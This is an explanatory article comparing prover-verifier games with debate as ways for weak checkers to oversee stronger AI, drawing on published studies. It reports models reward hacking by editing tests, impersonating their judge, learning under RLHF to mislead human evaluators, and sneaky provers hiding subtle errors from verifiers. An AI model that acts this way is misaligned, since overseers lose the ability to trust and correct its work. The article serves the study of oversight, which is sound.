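# Prover–verifier games compared with AI safety via debate

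## What problem do prover–verifier games and debate both try to solve?

Prover–verifier games and debate are two methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people or models who check their work. Both set up a contest over an answer in the hope that a checker who could not have produced the answer can still decide whether to accept it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two models argue against each other before a human judge. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a game in which a stronger model, the prover, tries to persuade a weaker one, the verifier, while the verifier learns which arguments to believe.

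Prover–verifier games and debate both try to solve a problem researchers call scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) frames it as whether an overseer can evaluate and steer a more capable system while using far fewer resources than that system and without being able to reproduce its reasoning. This matters most during training, when the overseer's verdicts shape the model.

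### A program with one flaw

Suppose a strong model has to write a program that reports whether a sorted list contains a given number. The program uses binary search, which looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the number, and repeats. But its starting range leaves out the last entry, so it reports that the list 2, 5, 9 does not contain 9. It handles every other position correctly. A weaker checker must accept or reject the program.

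An experienced programmer would find this mistake quickly. It represents the same kind of mistake in a program of many thousands of lines, which the checker can neither rewrite nor follow in full. The checker can try a few inputs, but most inputs will pass. The checker can also ask the model for an explanation, but a capable model can fluently explain why the search covers the whole list, whether or not it does.

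### What happens when approval is the reward

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, which gives each output a number called a reward and makes high-reward outputs more likely. If the reward is the checker's approval, the flawed program gets the same reward as the correct one as long as nobody tries the last entry. An explanation that steers the checker away from the end of the list may get a higher reward than an honest one. Training strengthens any behavior that wins approval, even when the output is incorrect. This is usually called reward hacking, and it doesn't require a persuasive explanation. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that edit the test cases so that they always pass, when a small misconfiguration in the training environment allows it.

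A checker does more harm by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the first mistake teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment very close to the program example. Ten students with Python experience had up to ten minutes to evaluate each program and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot study, the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated this in training by rewarding the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available. After training, the students approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, though the programs were hardly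 more likely to be correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Some of the new programs were partly wrong but still passed every test the students wrote.

Two later experiments make it less likely that the result was due to the crude reward, which consisted of two simple tests, or to the small size of the model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics and rewarded it with the verdicts of a weaker judge model that stayed fixed throughout. In the version without an opponent, the model's accuracy improved at first, then fell while its reward kept rising. The model had learned, among other tricks, to insert commentary that impersonated the judge, and it was doing so about 90% of the time by the time training was 30% complete.

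Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on grade-school mathematics, using the model's own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. In a control with the same algorithm and data, but with a reward for matching the known answer, approval did not inflate and accuracy rose by three points. This is good evidence that training for the judge's approval caused the inflation. The size of the gap between approval and correctness depended partly on the design, however. Zhou suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low, and the gap shrank to between 9 and 13 points when reasoning was restored.

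Zhou also found that making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one under review cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. But this protection depends on how often the judge can solve the problem alone. A checker who cannot write the search program, or the much larger program it stands for, cannot use this remedy.

The control in Zhou's experiment relied on ground-truth labels, which are trusted records of whether each answer is correct. An answer key supplies them for school mathematics, and a thorough test suite does so for many programs. Kenton and colleagues remark that where labels exist, a developer can reward correctness directly. They use labels only to measure results, because the tasks that most need oversight, such as open-ended research, have no answer key.

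### The interactive proof

Computer scientists studied a similar situation in the 1980s. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989; first circulated in 1985) describes a conversation between a prover with unlimited computing power, who may lie, and a verifier with little computing power. László Babai independently developed a related idea, with the wizard Merlin as prover and King Arthur as verifier. Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* describes Merlin as "infinitely intelligent but never trusted" and Arthur as reasonable but impatient.

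An example in the 1989 paper shows how a weak party can catch a strong one lying. The prover claims that a number y is not a perfect square in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The verifier has no fast way to check this, so it flips a coin in secret. On heads, the verifier sends the prover a random square, and on tails, it sends a random square multiplied by y. The prover must then say how the coin landed.

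- If the claim is true, the two kinds of number are different, because multiplying a square by y gives a non-square. A powerful prover can tell them apart and answers correctly every time.
- If the claim is false, y is itself a square, and so is every number the verifier sends. Heads and tails look identical, and the prover can only guess.

After twenty coin flips, a lying prover has about a one-in-a-million chance of having guessed them all correctly. The verifier doesn't need to understand how the prover works. As Goldwasser and colleagues put it, the verifier only has to trust the randomness of its own coin.

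A proof system of this kind needs two properties. For the search program they come to this:

- **Completeness.** If the program is correct, there is a prover who can get the checker to accept it.
- **Soundness.** If the program misses the last entry, no prover can get the checker to accept it, however clever the explanation.

Either property is easy to have alone, since a checker can be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything. Both properties allow for a small chance of error. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) write ε_c for the largest probability of rejecting a correct program when the prover is honest, and ε_s for the largest probability of accepting an incorrect program with any prover. They require ε_c + ε_s < 1. This excludes checkers whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the program is correct, such as one who flips a coin and so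 has ε_c = ε_s = ½.

Soundness is a demanding standard because it must hold against any prover. A checker who rarely errs on ordinary programs may still be unsound, because training can find the few flawed programs that the checker would accept. The students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues became less reliable in this way, although they themselves had not changed.

The classical theory of the 1980s deals with precise mathematical statements and a verifier that follows a written procedure. In the AI setting, Hammond and Adam-Day assume that formally specifying the programming task is impractical and that the verifier must learn its procedure from examples. Soundness then becomes a matter of degree. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, define it against provers from the same model family as the honest one, and in practice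 test it with a limited set of attacks. The classical prover is an outside party, but an AI overseer controls the model's execution, an advantage that *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) takes as its starting point.

### Terms from game theory

A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Debate is zero-sum because exactly one debater wins. A prover–verifier game generally is not, because the prover and the verifier both do well when the verifier accepts a correct search program. Their interests clash only when the program is wrong.

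A Nash equilibrium is a stable outcome of a game, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. A stable outcome is not necessarily a good one. For example, if the verifier ignores whatever the prover sends and the prover sends nothing useful, neither can improve the result without the other, so they can stay in that state indefinitely. Anil and colleagues call this a coordination problem.

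In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, anticipating that the other will respond as well as it can. If the verifier leads, it can commit to a procedure that accepts sound evidence and nothing else, and the prover's best reply is then to supply sound evidence whenever it exists. Anil and colleagues proved, for an idealised version of their game, that if the verifier commits first and sees the particular problem only afterwards, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound procedures. If the prover commits first, the result fails, and the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information about the right answer.

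These results describe the equilibria a game may settle into, but they don't guarantee that training will reach them. Debate models are usually trained by self-play, in which a model improves by playing against copies of itself, as chess and Go programs have done. Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play would come close to an equilibrium in which both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, but they left this for experiments to test.

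### The two designs and the one-sided baseline

In consultancy, the simplest arrangement, a single model argues for an answer and the checker decides, with no opponent to reply. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced it as a baseline for debate and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In the open consultancy of Elasky and colleagues, the model defends an answer it produced itself, which is a fairer comparison because the model doesn't have to argue for something it would not endorse. Consultancy is also the everyday case, since a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes.

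A standard prover–verifier game keeps the single speaker and trains the listener. The 2021 version used small neural networks, with a prover that argued for a given answer regardless of the truth. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models and school mathematics. Their prover is rewarded for correct and convincing solutions when it plays the helpful role, and for incorrect and convincing solutions when it plays the sneaky role. A smaller verifier learns from ground-truth labels to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the search program example, the sneaky prover would submit the version that skips the last entry, it would be labelled incorrect, and the verifier would learn to check the ends of lists. The researchers compare their set-up to consultancy because the verifier sees one solution at a time.

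Debate in its standard form adds a second speaker and leaves the judge unchanged. In the 2018 proposal, two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human then decides who said the most true and useful things. If one model submits the flawed search program, the other can win by telling the judge to use it to search for 9 in the list 2, 5, 9. The judge then only has to run that one case instead of finding the flaw. Debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

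Prover–verifier games usually set one prover against a trained verifier, and debate usually puts two debaters before a fixed judge, but both designs have variants that do not fit these descriptions. The 2018 debate paper already suggested training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts, because human time is expensive. Kenton and colleagues replace the two rival answers with one model that solves the problem and a critic that attacks the solution, and in the version by Elasky and colleagues the critic is free to agree. Among prover–verifier games, Anil and colleagues tested their verifier by freezing it and optimising the prover's messages against it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged and trains a separate translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check. Hammond and Adam-Day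 define prover–verifier games so broadly that debate becomes one of them, with two provers and one verifier.

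## How does a prover–verifier game train its players?

Researchers first trained prover–verifier games on single messages between small networks, and three years later on full written solutions from language models.

### The one-message game

In the game that Anil and colleagues designed, the prover looks at a yes-or-no problem and sends one message. The verifier reads the message and assigns a probability to each answer. Each player has a loss, a number that training reduces:

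- The verifier's loss is −log p(correct answer), where p is the probability it assigned.
- The prover's loss is −log p(yes), whatever the correct answer is.

If the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the prover's loss is about 0.1 whatever the correct answer is. The verifier's loss is also about 0.1 if the correct answer is yes, but about 2.3 if it is no, so the players' interests conflict when the answer is no. The verifier cannot ask the prover questions, so the game suits only claims with a written proof that the verifier can check alone. Hammond and Adam-Day list this class as NP.

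The order of moves affects whether the verifier learns to check the prover. A player moves by fixing its strategy, which for a network means its weights. Anil and colleagues compared eight orders, which differ in who moves first and when the problem appears. In four of them, the verifier sees the problem before it moves. It can then settle on the right answer to that problem and ignore the prover, so it never learns to check anything.

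In another order, the prover moves first and the problem comes last, so the prover does best by sending noise. A verifier that adapts to the prover will use any informative message to reject false claims, and the prover loses more from those rejections than it gains on the true claims. The researchers call this failure "flood-the-zone", after a disinformation tactic. If both players move at once and the problem comes afterwards, the coordination problem remains. That leaves the two orders in which the verifier moves first and sees the problem later.

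Training with the verifier as first mover takes a lot of computation, because every change to the verifier means working out the prover's best reply again. Anil and colleagues instead updated the two networks in turn, then froze the verifier and tested it by training the prover further and by adjusting the message itself to raise the verifier's score. They needed this test because a verifier can be accurate during training without checking anything, if it has learned to recognise some accidental feature of the prover's messages on false claims.

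"Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games" tests the game on two toy tasks. In the first, the prover sees a single bit, 0 or 1, and always wants the verifier to answer 1. It can send one of 16 symbols, but it cannot send the symbol 1 when the bit is 0 or the symbol 0 when the bit is 1. Receiving the symbol 1 therefore proves that the bit is 1, and the verifier should accept no other symbol as proof. In the second task, a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue cells contains one plus sign, and the verifier must report its colour while seeing only part of the grid. The prover learned to send the location of the plus. When the plus was not the colour the prover wanted reported, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch instead, and the verifier looked there and rejected it.

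For comparison, the researchers trained other verifiers with a prover that always argued for the correct answer. Both kinds of verifier accepted every true claim. Under attack, the game-trained verifiers rejected every false claim in the first task and at least 99% in the second, while the verifiers trained with an honest partner rejected none. (The paper's tables label these figures precision, but the captions call them specificity, the share of false claims rejected. Only specificity can be zero for a verifier that accepts every true claim.)

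This clearly demonstrates that a verifier needs to see false arguments in training. It is weak evidence about harder problems, because both tasks had a simple checking procedure that the researchers knew in advance. The researchers also caution that their attacks may have missed some false proofs.

### What goes wrong when only the answer counts

Later language-model games build on the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues. Their grade-school mathematics problems had known answers, so they could reward the model for correctness alone, and they tried this first. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible while still ending in the right answer.

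Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They judged the original model's solutions reliably but became slower and less accurate on the trained model's, especially for problems the model could not solve consistently. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors.

Kirchner and colleagues call the missing quality legibility, or how easily a reader can tell whether a solution is correct. A legible solution lets the reader check the result even if it doesn't show how the model reached it.

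More recent reasoning models show a similar problem, though less uniformly. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding only the final answer does not ensure that a reader can verify the reasoning, or that the answer depends on it. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models parts of the reasoning written by 12 larger open models and measured how often the small models could finish the problem. The most accurate of the 12, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh on this measure. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first, and the correlation between accuracy and usefulness to the small models was only −0.39. The 12 models also differ in many ways, so unlike the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, this comparison cannot isolate the effect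 of training.

### One round of training

The prover and the verifier in the 2024 experiment are both GPT-4-family models lightly trained on mathematical writing. The verifier is usually far smaller. The researchers added about 100,000 synthetic problems to a standard set of school word problems and randomly gave half of the combined set to each player, so that the two never train on the same problem. A program sets each solution's ground-truth label by comparing the final answer with the answer key.

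A round goes as follows:

1. The researchers collect solutions to the verifier's half of the problems, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. At first, all of them come from the original prover, whose mistakes are natural ones. In later rounds, solutions from the earlier helpful and sneaky provers replace some of these.
2. They train the small model to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
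3. They hold this verifier fixed and train the large model against it on the other half of the problems. A prompt assigns the role at random. In the sneaky role, it asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid.
4. They start the next round from the original weights of both models. Only the collection of solutions changes.

A trick that fools the verifier in one round becomes a labelled example in the next, so the prover has to look for another. In an example from OpenAI, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early sneaky solution follows the right steps but states that 5 × 9 is 36. A later one multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, then calculates consistently from there to get 75. To catch the second mistake, the reader has to reread the problem.

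The verifier's loss compares pairs of solutions to the same problem. Let V(x, z) be the score the verifier gives to solution z of problem x. For two solutions z₁ and z₂, the quantity to minimise is:

−E[ log σ( s · (V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂)) ) ] + λ · E[ V(x, z)² ]

Here E is an average over the training data, and s is +1 if only z₁ is correct and −1 if only z₂ is. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the correct solution scores 1 and the incorrect one scores −1, the first term is about 0.13. If the scores are swapped, it is about 2.13. The second term, with a small weight λ, keeps the scores centred near zero. Without it, adding any constant to all the verifier's scores for a problem would leave the loss unchanged.

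### Three ways to reward the prover

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards that balance two aims differently: fitting the assigned role (correct solutions from the helpful prover, incorrect ones from the sneaky prover) and convincing the verifier.

- **Signed relative convincingness.** The researchers subtract the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution that scores above average earns its adjusted score if it fits the role and loses that amount if it doesn't. Any other solution gets −1.
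- **Correctness-gated convincingness.** A solution that fits the role earns the verifier's score. Any other gets a fixed penalty of −2, which in practice was lower than any score.
- **Verifier score alone.** There are no roles, and the prover earns whatever score it gets. The researchers call this "iterative goodharting", after the tendency of a measure to stop working once it becomes a target.

The table applies these rules to four invented solutions whose scores average zero.

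| Solution | Verifier's score | Signed, helpful | Signed, sneaky | Gated, helpful | Gated, sneaky | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −2 | 1.5 |
| B, incorrect | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C, correct | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| D, incorrect | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The signed reward gives a helpful prover less for solution C, which is correct but unconvincing, than for solution B, which is incorrect but fairly convincing. The signed reward worked best despite this seemingly perverse ranking. With the gated reward, the sneaky prover did not consistently need more training steps each round to fool the verifier.

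Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the gated reward lets the two roles drift into different styles too quickly. Helpful solutions are mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly incorrect, so a verifier can do well by recognising the style. This is the same problem as the "tell" in the 2021 game. To check for it, they trained a very small model to guess which role wrote a solution. Under the signed reward, the model's guesses were almost perfect at the end of the first round and close to chance throughout the last. Under the gated reward, the roles stayed easy to tell apart.

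Rewarding the score alone made verifiers harder to fool in most cases, but it did not measurably help people judge the solutions. The only human data on this come from a pilot study whose design had problems.

### What the theorem assumes and concludes

Kirchner and colleagues also proved a theorem, which they call Theorem 1, that links the game to completeness and soundness. Their version of completeness is demanding, because it requires the helpful prover to solve every problem correctly as well as to convince the verifier. Soundness requires the verifier to give a score of zero to every incorrect solution. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

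- The verifier commits first, and the prover then responds as well as it can.
- The prover can be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem, and every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution.
- The verifier's loss is lowest only when its score, between 0 and 1, matches the label exactly.
- Any solution that fits the prover's role earns more than any solution that doesn't, and among those that fit, a higher score earns more.

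Under these assumptions, the verifier and the helpful prover have both properties exactly when they are part of a verifier-first Stackelberg equilibrium.

One direction of the proof assumes that both properties hold. The verifier then makes no mistakes, the helpful prover already earns the maximum, and the sneaky prover cannot gain because every incorrect solution scores zero. The other direction assumes an equilibrium in which the verifier's loss is zero. If the helpful prover got some problem wrong, it could earn more by switching to a correct solution. If the verifier gave some incorrect solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover would switch to it. Either case contradicts the equilibrium, because a player could still improve.

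The proof assumes that the verifier can reach zero loss. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, which adapts the proof, justifies this assumption on the grounds that the available verifiers include a perfect classifier. But a developer would want to know whether a small model can in fact classify every solution correctly. The theorem describes a successful game and gives no reason to expect that a weak verifier can succeed.

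The experiments also depart from the theorem in other ways. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models produce solutions at random and cannot represent every possible rule, and that there is no guarantee of finding an equilibrium efficiently. The signed reward also breaks the theorem's last assumption, as solutions B and C in the table show. The gated reward satisfies that assumption, apart from a difference in the range of scores, but training with it worked less well. So the support for the method comes mostly from the experiments.

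### How hard the verifiers were to fool

The researchers pretrained verifiers with between one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute and the same amount. Training went much the same way for verifiers with between about one thousandth and one sixtieth of the prover's compute. Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the sneaky prover needed more steps to find incorrect solutions that scored as well as the helpful prover's correct ones.

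Sharing weights could have caused part of that slowdown, since the helpful and sneaky provers are one model with two prompts. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers whose only task was to fool a given verifier, one for each of the three rewards. For the two rewards with roles, an attack succeeded once 95% of the attacker's solutions were incorrect and they scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct solutions. For the score-only reward, an attack succeeded once the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%.

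After the first round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted all three attacks for at least 8,000 training steps. For verifiers with a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept working until the fifth and last round. More rounds and larger verifiers both made attacks harder. However, the researchers describe their attacks as far from complete, and 8,000 steps was only the limit of the test. A developer who trained a prover for longer, or with a different reward, could still find a weakness.

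The method failed at both ends of the range of verifier sizes. When the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable, and the prover became weak and its solutions hard to follow. One of its solutions to the problem about Shawna's father mostly repeats promises to introduce useful notation, then ends with "385 dollars". A verifier this small may be unable to check the work.

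When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself. They could not rule out that poorly chosen training settings affected the results at either extreme of verifier size, and they had tuned the mix of old and new solutions only for verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute.

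### People with 45 seconds

The verifier stands in for a human, so the more important test is whether people also find the solutions easier to check. In the main study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements of solutions from the helpful prover at different rounds, the original model, and the model trained only for correctness. Contractors worked for at most four hours and were not told whether they had judged correctly, which limited the effects of practice and fatigue. The researchers excluded four contractors whose results were indistinguishable from guessing.

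Contractors became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, its solutions were about as legible as the original model's, and it solved many more problems. This is good evidence that training against a small model can preserve legibility for people, at least for short solutions to easy problems. The study left out about a third of the problems in each round because the prover had solved them either every time or never, leaving no correct and incorrect solutions to compare.

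The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. The abstract reports that people became worse at judging them as training progressed, but this result comes from an earlier pilot that the researchers call potentially flawed. Ten contractors had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Practice should have improved their judgment, but fatigue could explain the decline. The human data on legibility with the equal-sized verifier come from the same pilot.

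If the decline is real, the training that produces a legible helpful prover also produces a model that is good at deceiving people who are short of time. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using this model to generate subtle errors for training models that critique solutions.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI reports that the game achieved half of the improvement that came from training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* puts the final accuracies at about 60% for the game and 80% for correctness-only training. Kirchner and colleagues call this lost accuracy a legibility tax, after Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). The essay describes three kinds of tax on making a system safe: lost performance, development effort and delay. The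 legibility tax is a performance tax. According to Leike, companies in a highly competitive market cannot accept a large tax, so they may not adopt the method.

Some of this loss of accuracy may come from the set-up. The helpful prover's accuracy dipped at the end of each round, possibly because it shares weights with a model that is learning to give wrong answers. Kirchner and colleagues also note that their prover has to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it, and making that text readable might get in the way of solving the problem. They suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to turn its work into a readable solution. They also suggested this for safety, because training pressure on a model's working might teach it to hide its intentions.

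### Separating the solver from the translator

Yegon Kim and Juho Lee built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train the solver for correctness alone before the game starts, and the game trains only the translator and the verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier. In its sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. As before, the verifier learns from labels to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

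This weakens the completeness requirement. Kirchner and colleagues required the prover to be right about everything, but Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translation when the solver is right, since a realistic model will get some problems wrong however clearly it writes. They prove a matching theorem, which shows that an equilibrium in which the verifier moves first corresponds to a translator that always keeps the solver's answer and a verifier that is complete and sound.

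They tested the system on school mathematics with small open models: Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator, and Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. Accuracy on 1,024 test problems was as follows:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system lost almost no accuracy. But the prompt for the faithful role includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so the accuracy figures show little more than that the translator can copy an answer, which is easy. Whether the translations are legible is a harder question, and Kim and Lee did not test it with people.

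Kim and Lee's sample outputs give some reason for doubt. One problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translation calculates that the library lent 126 books today, then gives the answer 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation follows nearly the same steps and answers 126. The faithful version is shorter than it was before training, which Kim and Lee count in its favour, but it leaves out the one step that separates the right answer from the wrong one. This is only one example, but it shows how a solution can satisfy a trained verifier while a human reader has to fill in part of the argument.

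The last row of the table comes from Kim and Lee's reproduction of the 2024 method with open models. Like Kirchner and colleagues, they found that the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall after some time in training, and that the game lowered accuracy overall. The gap of almost 35 percentage points is much larger than the original one, but it is hard to know how much of it is due to the game, because Kim and Lee used weaker models, a different training algorithm and a different verifier loss, and gave the sneaky prover the correct answer to speed up training. They stopped in the fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. They also note that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have caused much of the loss. If so, letting the prover think first might recover much of the accuracy without a separate translator.

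### Labels, and later games that train the checker

All these language-model games depend on ground-truth labels. In the 2024 experiment, the verifier learns from the labels, which also determine whether a solution fits the prover's role. The labels cover only the final answer. This is cheaper than having experts mark every step, but a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as correct. Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to be less relevant where labels are too hard or expensive to obtain. They hope that a model trained to be legible on labelled problems would remain so on unlabelled ones, but they trained on a single dataset and did not test this.

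Prover–verifier games in machine learning have mainly been used to make a model's outputs easier to check, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes. Several later designs use a similar contest mainly to improve the checker. In *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), two provers choose which features of an input a classifier may see. One tries to help the classifier and the other tries to mislead it. The classifier can decline to answer when the evidence looks unreliable.

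Other designs apply the contest to individual steps of a solution, so each step needs a label. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a program labels each step by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution. The generator loses a point if it fails to introduce an error and gains nothing if the checker catches the error.

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labels steps by experiment. A "sneaky generator" rewrites a correct step, and another model tries several times to finish the solution from each version. The altered step counts as an error only if the model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version. A critic then writes a short analysis of the step and gives a verdict. The winner, either the generator or the critic, gets a reward of +1, and the loser gets −1. After two rounds of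 this training, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a set of solutions with human-marked errors, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. The game needs no new human marking, but the researchers used human-marked steps to prepare the generator and critic beforehand.

The critic and the sneaky generator start as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The critic still improved, whereas the equal-sized verifier in the 2024 experiment did not. The two results are not directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues measured how well the critic finds existing errors, while Kirchner and colleagues measured how long a verifier withstands a prover trained to defeat it. The critic also writes out its reasoning before deciding, whereas the 2024 verifier only produces a score. The sneaky generator was at first weaker than the critic, and Chen and colleagues got better results by pairing the improved generator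 with the older critic to keep the contest even.

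## How does debate train its players, and what does the judge do?

In debate, two models compete for a judge's verdict, and training adjusts them to win more often. The judge usually stays the same. The models will learn to tell the truth only if that is the best way to win.

### The game

In the game that Irving and colleagues designed, two models answer a question, then take turns making a fixed number of short statements before the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each model learns to maximise its chance of winning. Both debaters are normally copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched, since a much weaker opponent might be unable to refute a lie.

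Each debater picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A sneaky prover, by contrast, earns reward only for incorrect solutions.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins.

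A complete case for Bali would be a large tree of arguments, covering every rival destination, every objection and every reply. The debate follows only one path through this tree, but that path is evidence about the rest because each debater chooses the most damaging reply it can find. If Bali had a worse flaw than the passport problem, Alice would have raised it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where the best opening move depends on more continuations than anyone could examine. A novice can still count the final score of a single game, and the result suggests which opening was better, though much less so if the players are weak.

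This only works under rules that differ from those of ordinary discussion. A debater who changes position loses, so if Alice had answered Bali with "Hawaii", Bob should have won, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. A debater can also win by refuting just one of the opponent's statements. Human judges may find this unnatural and keep believing an emotionally convincing point after the other debater has shown that another of the opponent's points was misleading. The debate should continue until one side has nothing useful to add, even if the judge feels sure earlier. The judge in the example might have felt sure of Bali at the start, and then of Alaska after hearing about the passport.

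In an idealised mathematical version of the game, a judge can settle questions whose full justification would be far too long to read.

### The central claim and the hopes that depend on it

If the central claim is true, and refuting a lie is easier than getting away with one, Irving and colleagues hope that three other things are true as well:

- In every Nash equilibrium, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can.
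- Self-play can get close to such an equilibrium and stay there.
- At equilibrium, the debaters are about as capable as models trained without any safety measures.

Any of these could fail even if the central claim holds. For example, both debaters might learn to be honest and then, once there are no lies left to refute, lose the ability to refute them. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports a problem of this general kind in language models trained on prover–estimator debate, a variant in which one side splits a claim into subclaims and the other assigns each a probability. Guan and Hou carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but training did not reliably produce the behaviour the theory predicts at equilibrium.

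The central claim also depends on the judge, who may be swayed by things other than evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using debates about four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They had a language model rewrite one side's speeches to use one of four tricks: anchoring the judge on early information, fallacious reasoning, jargon, or length. Each of 369 people then judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. No single trick had a statistically significant effect.

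This is good evidence that rhetoric can sway human judges, but the design probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that moved at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away from it. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not respond to the rhetorical tricks. The experiment therefore does not test whether a debater trained to point out such tricks could cancel their effect.

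### When truth-telling wins

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, worked out conditions for honesty in a simplified game called feature debate. The world is a long list of facts, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Each statement by a debater reveals one fact. The debaters never lie about facts, because the judge could check a disputed one and punish the liar. The judge starts with accurate probabilities, updates them correctly, and stops listening after N statements from each side. A debater scores well if its answer is closer to the judge's final belief than its opponent's answer is.

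If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, either debater can reveal all of them, so the truth wins whatever the other does. With just one more relevant fact, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three ways this can happen, which the following examples illustrate:

- **Unfair questions.** A machine works only if all ten of its parts work, and each part has an even chance of working. In fact they all do. Each debater may reveal five facts. The honest debater reveals five working parts while the other reveals irrelevant facts, and the judge ends up giving the machine a 1 in 32 chance of working.
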